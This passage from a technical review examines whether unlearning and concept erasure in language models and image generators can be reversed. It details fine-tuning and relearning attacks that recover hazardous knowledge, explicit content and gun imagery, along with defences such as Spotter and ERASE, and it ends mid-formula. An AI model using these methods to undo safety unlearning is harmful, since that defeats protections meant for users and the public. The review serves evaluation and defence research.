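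Cai and colleagues' definition of undetectability is meant to avoid this trade-off, but the detectors test one feature vector at a time. Their method gives each photograph of a forgotten person a randomly chosen retained person as its target. A customer with five photographs of the same face would usually get features resembling five different people. Features from photographs of a stranger should be much more similar to one another, so the five photographs together could reveal the deletion even if no single one did.

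## Fine-tuning in language models: teaching or uncovering

The text used to fine-tune an unlearned language model may simply teach it what it had forgotten. One way to rule this out is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut taught a small network a set of arbitrary associations, then weakened them by training it on new ones. When they retrained the network on a few of the old associations, the others improved too. Because the associations were arbitrary, retraining on some couldn't have taught the network the others, so it must still have held traces of them.

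A toy formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer to question $i$ leads the wrong answers by

$$\text{lead}_i = g\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is what the model stores about that fact and $g$ is a setting that all the forgotten facts share. At the start, $g$ is 1 and every $s_i$ is 5. Unlearning can bring every lead down to zero by setting $g$ to 0, which hides the facts, or by setting every $s_i$ to 0, which deletes them. If fine-tuning on half of the facts then brings $g$ back to 1, the other half regain their lead of 5 if they were only hidden, and stay at 0 if they are gone. A method could also hide each fact with a separate setting, in which case training on half of them would do nothing for the rest.

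### Testing on facts the attacker didn't use

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. If $\theta$ is the original model's weights, $U$ the unlearning method and $Y$ the answer to some question, they require

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

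Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. One of their datasets contains questions about the years of major events in the 20th century. They divided it into five parts of 157 questions, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four and tested it on the fifth. They did the same with exam questions from unrelated subjects and with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, Negative Gradient with extra training on retained data, and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained data.

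They report a recovery rate, which compares accuracy $A$ on the held-out facts in two models after the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A(\text{unlearned, then fine-tuned})}{A(\text{original, then fine-tuned})}$$

For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods. The questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses slightly inflate this figure. If the original model gets 80% right and the unlearned one 70.4%, the rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would give on four options from both scores lowers the rate to 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

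This design addresses the objection that the attack taught the model the facts. Knowing when the World Health Organization began doesn't help a model date the first Moon landing, so if it gets the landing date right after training on the WHO date, it must have already had the landing date in its weights. The attack also teaches the model something about answering multiple-choice questions, but the original model receives the same training, so the ratio largely cancels that benefit. The dates are better evidence than the exam questions because a model can sometimes answer exam questions by reasoning from what it still knows.

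When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retained accuracy fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered most of the dates. The need to protect other knowledge was therefore not the only reason the methods failed.

They also tried the attack on a model that they knew still contained the facts it had unlearned. They taught it invented birthdays while the second half of its layers stayed frozen, so the birthdays had to be stored in the first half. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which could hide the birthdays but not delete them. To make the hiding as selective as possible, they had the model keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. So the attack can recover hidden facts even when only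 some of the birthdays are hidden.

A failed attack proves less than a successful one. Deeb and Roger expect the attack to miss facts that an unlearning method has hidden separately in different parts of the network, as in the last case of the toy formula. The design also works only with facts that don't help a model guess one another, so it can't test whether a model has forgotten a skill such as programming.

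### Facts added by fine-tuning

Invented birthdays have an advantage over real dates because some models never learned them. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned such a model on four parts of their birthday dataset, its best accuracy on the fifth part across many training runs was 31.2%. Guessing would be expected to give 25%, and selecting the best run could explain the difference.

They then taught the model all the birthdays, used each method to unlearn them, and attacked it as before. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model got nearly all the birthdays right, a model that had never been taught any would have a rate of a little over 31%. Those two methods therefore seem to have removed almost everything the attack could recover. The same two methods had failed on facts learned in pretraining.

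Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to undo. A fact from pretraining may also have appeared in hundreds of documents, which could make it harder to remove. In either case, an unlearning method that succeeds on benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented authors before unlearning them, may fail on what a model learned in pretraining. But one dataset isn't enough to show that fine-tuned facts are always easy to delete, and steering has brought back facts about these invented authors.

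### Related text without the answers

An attacker who has none of the forgotten facts can fine-tune on harmless related text, which Hu and colleagues call benign relearning. In one experiment, they trained Llama 2 to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned it, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and compared its continuations with the book using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for words shared in the same order. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, the average score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after it and 0.78 after the attack. General facts about the characters can't teach a model the novel's exact wording. Fine-tuning on public articles also brought answers to questions about hazardous knowledge back to about their original quality.

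As with the invented author's two book titles, Hu and colleagues put this down to links between words. Unlearning makes each word of the forgotten text less likely, but it may leave the link from one word to the next intact. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on lists of common names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so that "Mark" was never the next word to learn, and gave it 100 new lists ending in "Anthony". The table shows how often the pair came back:

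| Fine-tuning | Pair appeared once in the original training | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| After 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| After 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Half of the pair restored the other half more easily when the original link between them was stronger. This could be why language models recover famous subjects more easily than obscure ones.

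The same experiment also hints that the form of the text matters. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish did. English women's names restored it 20% of the time, even though "Anthony" was not among them.

### Sentence form or topic

BLUR, a later benchmark by Hu and others, suggested that recovery depends on the topic of the fine-tuning text, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes most of the differences to how the tests were run. In BLUR's tests on a model that had forgotten Harry Potter, text about Harry restored the most, text about wizards and magic restored less, and *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text, restored the least. These tests trained for one pass through each text, so longer texts got more training steps, and recovery rose and fell during training.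 Most of the differences disappeared when every text got the same number of steps and was judged by its best score. For Harry Potter, *Lorem ipsum* then did about as well as text about Harry.

That would rule out teaching completely, but the score was ROUGE-L, which is a poor measure of facts. In an example from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the right answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. A model that has started to write nonsense can therefore raise its score just by writing ordinary sentences again.

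The main experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* avoids this problem by counting only exact names. A Llama 2 model had learned about the 200 TOFU authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. The researchers compared two fine-tuning texts. One matched the test questions in topic and consisted of other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won. The other matched them in form and consisted of questions asking for the full names of authors the model had not unlearned.

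To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one sentence into another and divided by the length of the longer one:

$$\text{Sim}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. On average, the questions with the same form had a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and those with the same topic had a similarity of 0.23. Two measures based on grammar ranked both sets of questions in the same order.

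In one set of results, the text with the same topic recovered no names at all, while the text with the same form recovered 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23. The researchers also ran both attacks on a Llama 2 chat model that had learned only the other 190 authors. It never produced a forgotten name, so the excess recovery is the whole 80%. The names must have come from the unlearned model. (There were at most ten or so test questions, so 80% means about eight names.)

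It is less certain that form matters more than topic in general. The same-topic text contains the forgotten names, but it mostly gives a name followed by a fact, while the test gives facts and requires a name. Language models often learn a statement in one direction without being able to reverse it. That would explain why the retrained model couldn't name the authors even after training on text about them, and it may have limited the unlearned model too. A fairer comparison would use questions about the same authors whose answers are also names.

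A second test used what Llama 2 had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on questions and answers about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and *Star Wars*, worded like the ten test questions, improved its answers far more than fine-tuning it on paragraphs about Harry, even though the paragraphs at least partly answered five of the ten. Because only the first text was in question-and-answer form, some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions. Some scores also rose above the original model's, which recovered knowledge alone wouldn't explain. The comparison should have used an original model fine-tuned on the same text, as Deeb and Roger's recovery rate does.

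The researchers' explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases in an answer. They found that unlearning raised the model's loss on stock phrases ("The full name of the author is") much more than its loss on the name itself. They then gave the model the opening of the answer, up to the point where the name should come. Without any fine-tuning, it produced the right name in up to 90% of cases. This is better evidence than the fine-tuning results, because the opening only repeats information from the question. In the toy formula, $g$ corresponds to the stock phrase, and fine-tuning on text of the same form increases it again.

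Similarity in sentence form to the forgotten text can't fully explain recovery. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts written as plain sentences and recovered them by training on multiple-choice questions, so an attacker doesn't have to imitate the forgotten text. However, their training questions had the same format as their test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compares similarity to the forgotten text with similarity to the test questions, and finds that for a forgotten science article, training on text structured like the article restores more than training on text structured like the test questions.

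### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by how much it damages retained knowledge and how much the model recovers after fine-tuning. They call forgetting catastrophic if the retained knowledge collapses too, and reversible if fine-tuning returns performance on the forget set almost to its original level.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make the language model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the data to be forgotten and 65.5% on the retained data. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on everything it had unlearned.

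| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, fine-tuned | Retained accuracy, unlearned | Retained accuracy, fine-tuned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three unlearned models appear badly damaged. Fine-tuning restored the two that were unlearned at lower learning rates, including the knowledge they were meant to retain, but it could barely restore the third. The third model's forgetting is irreversible only because unlearning damaged the whole network.

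Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this difference inside the models. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The researchers check whether the main direction has turned, and how far the layer's average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions. If it has moved by $a_i$ along one and $b_i$ along the other in layer $i$, the PCA distance over $L$ layers is

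$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}.$$

They also use CKA, the similarity measure that Kim and colleagues applied to image networks, and Fisher information, which estimates how strongly each weight affects the predictions. In the repairable models, these measures stayed close to their original values or returned to them after fine-tuning.

Within one model and unlearning method, a large PCA distance predicts poor recovery, but this does not always hold across methods. A Llama 3 model unlearned with gradient ascent had a distance of 2.6 and recovered to 77.2%, while one unlearned with negative preference optimization, a related but gentler method, had a distance of 1.3 and recovered to 43.6%. The distance tracks a layer's average activation along only two of thousands of directions, so it misses most of what unlearning can change.

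Fine-tuning also succeeded where lighter attacks failed. In another Yi-6B model, gradient ascent had reduced forget accuracy from 78.9% to zero. Rewording the input, adding a jailbreak prompt, showing the model five forgotten examples and rounding its weights to four bits all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%. A model in this state performs poorly on any prompt, so the result is weak evidence about milder unlearning. By contrast, Singh and colleagues raised one RMU model's forget accuracy by 43 points by rewording questions and putting other solved questions before them.

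The researchers then varied what they fine-tuned this model on. The percentages at the top of the table give the amount of text relative to the forget set:

| Fine-tuning text | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retained data | 0.1% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.0% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

The bottom row doesn't clearly show uncovering. Unrelated text can't teach a model the forgotten abstracts, but it may have repaired the model's general ability to predict text without bringing back anything about these particular documents. The forget set consists of documents with no questions to answer, so "accuracy" very likely means how often the model predicts the next token correctly, which any working language model can do for much of an abstract or a program it has never read. The original model scored 65.5% on the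 retained data, almost exactly the 65.7% that fine-tuning on unrelated text restored here. A model retrained without the forget set would show how much of that 65.7% is possible without having seen these documents, but the experiment didn't include one. The top row doesn't help, because at 100% the attack trains on the same text it tests.

Xu and colleagues' example of lasting forgetting without wider damage is also not clear-cut. The method, which updates only the most influential weights, reduced forget accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But retained accuracy had dropped by 14 points, and the attacker had none of the forgotten text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

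### A method that mostly held

The best counter-evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, whose method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the material it should forget while preserving its other outputs. They wrote 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are names, dates and places, and the questions are not multiple choice. Another language model grades the answers, and a fact counts as remembered if the tested model correctly answers any of about 30 versions of the question. On this strict test of unlearning, the original Llama 3.2 3B model scored 76%.

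The first attacks fine-tuned several unlearned models without using any forgotten facts. The training data was either unrelated general knowledge or the retained questions, which cover neighbouring subjects such as other space missions.

| Method | Forget accuracy, unlearned | After unrelated questions | After retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Gradient with retained data | 2% | 51% | 53% |
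| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

KL-Div closely resembles JensUn but uses a different measure of distance between outputs. Half of the forgotten facts came back in the first two models, and questions about other subjects are very unlikely to have taught the model facts such as who died first at Salem. All the methods used several wordings of each question in training, so varied wording alone doesn't explain why JensUn resisted relearning better.

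Singh and colleagues then gave the attacker the forgotten questions and answers for two of the five subjects. On the other three, the model unlearned with JensUn got 3 of 60 questions right after 200 steps of fine-tuning, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew all five subjects equally well, it would have got about 46 of these right. The attack did no better within a single subject. After training on ten of the Salem questions, the model answered one of the other ten correctly.

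Even some of the nine answers may be lucky guesses rather than memories. Each question had many versions, so a guess had many chances to be counted as correct, and there was no comparison with a model that had never learned these facts to measure how often guesses succeed.

The low score isn't proof of deletion either. The attacker trained on only 40 questions, compared with 628 in Deeb and Roger's experiments. A thousand training steps on so few questions could also damage the model's other knowledge, and Singh and colleagues didn't report the same attack on the original model. If that model also lost many of its 46 answers, the score of 9 would be much weaker evidence of deletion.

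The type of question probably matters too. Attacks recovered at least 88% of the RMU model's pretrained knowledge in Deeb and Roger's tests, but here the RMU model went only from 12% to 24%. The attacks differed, but so did the task, and recognizing a date among four is easier than producing it. Hu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning an RMU model easily restored multiple-choice answers but not written ones. JensUn's model may therefore still hold facts that it can't produce in writing, and a multiple-choice version of the two-subject attack would be a simple way to test this.

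## Erased concepts in image generators

Fine-tuning an image generator on unrelated pictures can bring back forgotten objects and painting styles, just as fine-tuning a language model on unrelated text can bring back forgotten facts. People routinely fine-tune published image generators to draw a particular pet or product, so an erased concept can return without anyone attacking the model.

### How erasure changes the model

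A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the image network takes the noisy picture and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of it. A text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the image network through its cross-attention layers. These layers link words to parts of the picture. To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, the network also predicts the noise for an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

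$$\epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)], \quad s > 1.$$

This is called guidance. Concept erasure changes the trained weights so that prompts for one concept no longer produce it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, sort the methods into three families:

- Guidance-based methods, such as ESD, reverse the guidance. If $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction and $c$ is "Van Gogh", ESD trains the network to predict $\epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)]$, which steers the picture away from Van Gogh.
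- Attention-based methods, such as Forget-Me-Not, fine-tune the model to weaken the link between the concept's name and the picture.
- Closed-form methods, such as UCE, calculate new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, without any training.

The three families differ greatly in how much of the model they change. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for erasing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD adjusted 816 million weights (76% of the model) and took three and a half hours, while UCE adjusted 19 million and took 1.4 seconds. Methods in all three families are meant to change what the model draws for certain prompts, which doesn't require removing its ability to draw a parachute.

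### Recovery under ordinary fine-tuning

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, made Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget cars, ships and birds, and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other objects. After erasure with ESD, the model generated the forgotten objects for 19% of the prompts for them, and fine-tuning raised this to 99%. With EraseDiff, the figure rose from 0.2% to 99.5%. UCE and MACE both edit cross-attention with a formula, and their figures stayed at 2 to 3% and below 5%, respectively.

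But a model that scores low on these prompts can evidently still draw the objects, even though their names no longer produce them. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, a model that had unlearned cars with MACE drew one when asked for an airplane. They found similar accidents with UCE.

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested a milder and very common kind of fine-tuning. They erased guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the model for 200 steps on four photographs of one dog. They used three popular techniques: DreamBooth, which usually trains the whole image network; LoRA, which trains small added weight modules; and Custom Diffusion, which trains mainly part of the cross-attention. The table shows how often the model produced the erased concept when given ordinary prompts for it. SPM erases with small adapters, Co-Erasing uses example pictures as well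 as text, and ResAlign is a defence that accounts for later fine-tuning.

| Method | Guns, before | Guns, DreamBooth | Guns, LoRA | Guns, Custom Diffusion | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, highest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 30% | 32% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 30% | 42% | 50% |
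| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 10% |

Most of these increases are small. The figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a two-point rise is probably a single picture. The effect was larger with prompts that an algorithm had optimized to get around the erasure. Before training on the dog photographs, these prompts produced guns 20% of the time with ESD and 10% with Co-Erasing. Afterwards they did so 46 to 60% and 38 to 48% of the time, depending on the technique. A second set of adversarial prompts became less effective against ESD, falling from 47% to between 24% and 32%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Explicit content also returned. With UCE, ordinary prompts produced it 28% of the time before DreamBooth and 54% afterwards.

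Four photographs of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns, so that ability must have survived the erasure. Fine-tuning may have restored it partly by repairing the model in general, because the ESD model's pictures also matched unrelated prompts slightly better afterwards. The paper doesn't report how often the original model draws guns for the same prompts, so it's unclear how complete the recovery was.

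ESD's 24% here is far below the 99% in the earlier experiment. Pictures of many different objects probably have more in common with cars and ships than pictures of one dog have with guns, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

### Why the edited weights matter

Fine-tuning undoes an erasure when the two pull the same weights in opposite directions. If $L_f$ is the fine-tuning loss and $L_u$ the loss that the erasure method minimized, a small fine-tuning step of size $\lambda$ changes $L_u$ by about

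$$\Delta L_u \approx -\lambda\, \nabla L_f \cdot \nabla L_u.$$

When the product of the gradients is negative, the step raises $L_u$ and undoes a little of the erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, some of the concept always returns if the fine-tuning gradients overlap at all with the directions that erasure suppressed.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared two versions of the erasure method ESD. ESD-X changes only the cross-attention weights in the image network, and ESD-U changes all the others. They fine-tuned the erased models on up to 500 pictures, starting with those closest in meaning to the erased concept, and tested them at checkpoints numbered 0 to 9. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of the pictures and a second score,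 for how well the pictures matched the prompt, came close to the original model's.

| Method | Weights edited | Golf ball revived | Van Gogh revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-U | All except cross-attention | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 6 |
| ESD-X | Cross-attention only | Checkpoint 4 | Never |
| UCE | Cross-attention only | Erasure failed | Never |
| Receler | Small added adapters | Never | Never |

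After ESD-U erased the golf ball, fine-tuning on only 50 pictures brought it back. Aladawi and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-U, so it can reverse the edits directly. ESD-X instead breaks the connection between the words "Van Gogh" and the style, and fine-tuning on unrelated pictures does little to rebuild it.

This explanation is plausible, but editing only cross-attention does not always prevent recovery, since the golf ball also returned under ESD-X. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that a style is spread over many layers while an object is more concentrated, so fewer weights have to change to restore the object. One style and one object are too few to test this. Saying that the style "never" returned also leaves out some recovery, because recognition of Van Gogh's style rose from about 5% to 19% under ESD-X and from 11% to 24% under UCE, though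 both stayed below the threshold.

ESD-X leaves the layers that produce the brushwork unchanged, so it is closer than the other version to merely hiding the style. Yet its erasure lasted longer under fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, so resistance to such fine-tuning is poor evidence that a method deleted anything.

An experiment by Li, Xiong and colleagues also suggests that editing fewer weights helps. They erased guns several times with the same training objective, varying which attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) they froze. With no heads frozen, guns returned in 34% of pictures after DreamBooth. Freezing the 30 heads that normally change least during fine-tuning reduced this to 6%, and freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones reduced it to 4%. The choice of heads mattered only for the optimized prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time with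 the stable heads frozen and about 40% with either of the other sets frozen.

The edits can also reveal what a company erased. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a model's weights with those of the public original and identify the erased concepts within seconds, without generating any images.

### Restoring a style with its own pictures

Training on pictures of the erased concept is much faster, but it can also teach the model the concept anew. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to restore Van Gogh's style in six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added small LoRA modules to the attention layers of each model's image network and trained only those modules. The training pictures came from a set of 2,000 that the original model had generated in Van Gogh's style. Each run took 100 steps with one picture per step, so it used at most 100 of them.

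After the attack, a classifier detected the style in 81.5% to 98.5% of pictures for four methods (ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, which sets selected weights to zero). SPM and UCE had only partly removed the style, which still appeared in about half of their pictures before the attack. For the paper's own method, CeFlune, the detection rate rose from 1% to 100%. Only AdvUnlearn largely resisted the attack, with its rate rising from 8% to 27.5%.

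AdvUnlearn probably resisted the attack because it edits the text encoder. The attack added modules only to the image network, so the edited encoder kept sending that network altered vectors for "Van Gogh". Training the text encoder as well would show whether the resistance depends on where the attacker puts the modules.

For the other models, the experiment measures both how much of the style remained and how quickly they can relearn it. A model can learn a style quickly even if it has seen almost no art. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on nine million photographs, after filtering out nearly all the art. They then used LoRA to teach it the styles of 17 artists, with between 9 and 50 paintings for each. When its images were compared with those from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name, 76% of participants thought the photograph-trained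 model matched the style better.

That model is the closest thing to a retrained reference for styles, but the two experiments used different training pictures and measures, so their results can't be subtracted from each other. Running the same 100 steps on the photograph-trained model would give the excess recovery. Until someone does this, comparing the methods is more informative than looking at raw recovery, because all six models had the same training.

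Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, restore concepts by running ESD's training in reverse. They change the minus sign in its target to a plus, so that the erased model learns to predict

$$\epsilon_0(\varnothing) + \eta\,[\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)].$$

The attack works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator with a different design. Averaged over six erasure methods, the rate of explicit content rose from 9% to 40% on Stable Diffusion and from 8% to 50% on FLUX. The original model supplies both the targets and the training pictures, so anyone able to run the attack could use that model instead. It also means that this attack, too, partly teaches the concept again rather than only recovering what erasure left behind.

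### Reawakening several concepts at once

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, offer a theory of why erased concepts can return. They treat the match between prompt and picture as a function $F(y, \theta, z)$ of the prompt $y$, the weights $\theta$ and the picture's internal representation $z$. A low value means a good match. Erasure raises $F$ for one concept, and changing any of the three inputs could lower it again. Most earlier attacks change the prompt, while LURE changes the weights. The theory gives the required change as

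$$\delta_\theta = H_\theta^{-1}\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta F(y, \theta_0, z_0) - \nabla_\theta F(y, \theta_e, z_e)\bigr],$$

where the subscripts 0 and $e$ stand for the original and erased models, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $F$ curves. With a single weight, this is the difference in slope divided by the curvature. If the slope is 0 in the original and 6 in the erased model, and the curvature is 3, the weight has to move by −2.

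The derivation assumes that the network is smooth and that $H_\theta$ has an inverse. The second assumption is doubtful for a large network, where many combinations of weights can change without affecting the output. The formula is also reliable only for small changes. More importantly, the theory doesn't show that a few pictures are enough to find a change of weights that restores the concept. Such a change must exist, because returning to the original weights would restore it.

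Restoring several concepts together is harder because they share the same attention and convolution weights, so training on one can disturb another. Sun and colleagues measure this interference by the cosine between two concepts' gradients, which they expect to lie between 0 and 1. But the concepts would conflict only if the cosine were negative, because a positive cosine means that a small training step for one also helps the other. To reduce interference, the researchers add a loss that pushes the model's noise predictions for different concepts toward right angles.

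LURE fine-tunes the image network for 1,000 steps on three pictures per concept. In a model that had unlearned four objects with UCE, LURE raised accuracy on golf balls from 0.2% to 100% and on parachutes from 0% to 95.8%, about the same as the original model. In another test, simply training on several concepts together reached 13% accuracy on tench (a fish), compared with 70% for LURE.

Part of that gain comes from a separate classifier in LURE, trained on real images of the concepts, that accepts a picture only if the intended concept is its top prediction. Without this check, accuracy on tench was 36%. LURE also had some effect on other concepts. In the model with four erased objects, accuracy on gas pumps, which it was meant to keep, fell from 76% to 70%.

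Sun and colleagues conclude that erasure leaves the underlying knowledge in place, but they didn't test a model that had never learned the concepts. The three pictures LURE uses may be enough to teach a model a new concept, since DreamBooth can teach one an unfamiliar dog from four photographs. Running LURE on an invented object would show how much of its success comes from the pictures.

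## Changes to the network that resist recovery

Some defences stop the attack they were designed for, and a few allow less recovery than a retrained network does. Few researchers have tested them against other attacks, so it's much less clear whether they would stop those.

Ordinary unlearning may leave so much information about a class behind because it concentrates its changes in a small part of the network. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, studied masks like SalUn's, which select the weights to train. At equal compute, the choice of weights didn't explain how recoverable the class was, and the masks were barely specific to that class. Even before masking, about 92% of the energy of the forget-set gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, was in the late layers. The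 earlier layers could therefore still separate the class from others. The researchers suggest that effective unlearning may need a loss that acts directly on the features.

### Scattering the forgotten class

Spotter, the defence by Ha and colleagues, has such a loss. Like DELETE, it trains the model toward the original probabilities with the forget class taken out, and it also trains on altered copies of the forget images to protect neighbouring classes. It then adds a penalty on the average cosine similarity between the features $z_i$ of the $n$ images in a forgotten class:

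$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Lowering this penalty pulls the features apart, which spoils the average that the prototype attack depends on. If the average similarity is $s$, a prototype made from $k$ images gives a new image of the class a cosine score of roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1/k + (1 - 1/k)\,s}}.$$

With five images, the score is 0.94 for a tight cluster ($s = 0.9$) and 0.19 at $s = 0.1$. Even unlimited images would raise the score at $s = 0.1$ only to 0.32.

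The table shows how much of the forgotten classes the prototype attack recovered with five images per class:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 58.70% | 44.58% |
| Spotter, penalty weight 0.1 | 62.12% | 88.32% |
| Spotter, penalty weight 1 | 0.24% | 3.00% |

Without the penalty, the attack recovered 99.7% on CIFAR-10. At weight 1 Spotter easily passes the retraining standard. At 0.1 it narrowly fails on CIFAR-10 and fails by 44 points on CIFAR-100. General damage doesn't explain the low recovery at weight 1, because test accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes was 94.0%, the same as in the original model. After Spotter removed 500 people from the face-recognition network, the attack recovered 7.1% of their pictures, compared with 78.9% from the retrained reference, and accuracy on everyone else was 98.9%. (Falling so far below the reference could reveal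 who had asked for deletion.)

Spotter also works when added to other methods. Combined with SalUn on CIFAR-10, it lowered recovery from 95.34% to 0.34%, but a plot of the features still showed a small cluster of forgotten images at one edge. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype computed from this cluster could rebuild part of the class. They argue that attackers couldn't target the cluster without knowing how the features of the whole class are distributed. This isn't convincing, because an attacker with the weights can compute the features of their own photographs and look for a cluster among them.

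Their reruns, which repeated the attack 500 times for each number of images, are better evidence. The highest recovery was 0.76% with one image, 1.32% with five, 1.38% with ten and 2.26% with a hundred. If the cluster held 5% of the class, about 25 of the single-image attacks should have started from inside it, but none recovered even 1%. Either the cluster is tiny or the attack is weak because the new row in the head rarely gets the highest score.

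A linear probe may still recover a forgotten class whose features are too scattered for an averaged prototype to match. Suppose each forgotten image has a feature vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, plus a value of 0.1 in one extra coordinate that is zero for every other class. The similarity between any two of these vectors is about 0.01, so the penalty is almost zero, and a prototype from five images gives a new one a score of about 0.02. A linear probe can still use the extra coordinate to identify the class every time. The prototype attack had already missed SCRUB's forgotten classes in much the same way. Ha and colleagues measured Spotter's resistance with the prototype attack, so a probe might still recover the class. They offer no formal guarantee and leave adaptive attackers to future work.

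### Moving features onto a retained class

ERASE, the method by Cai and colleagues, is a defence against probes. It moves each forgotten feature to the corresponding position within a retained class. With a single feature and Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes, the new value is

$$u = \mu_k + \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_c}(z - \mu_c),$$

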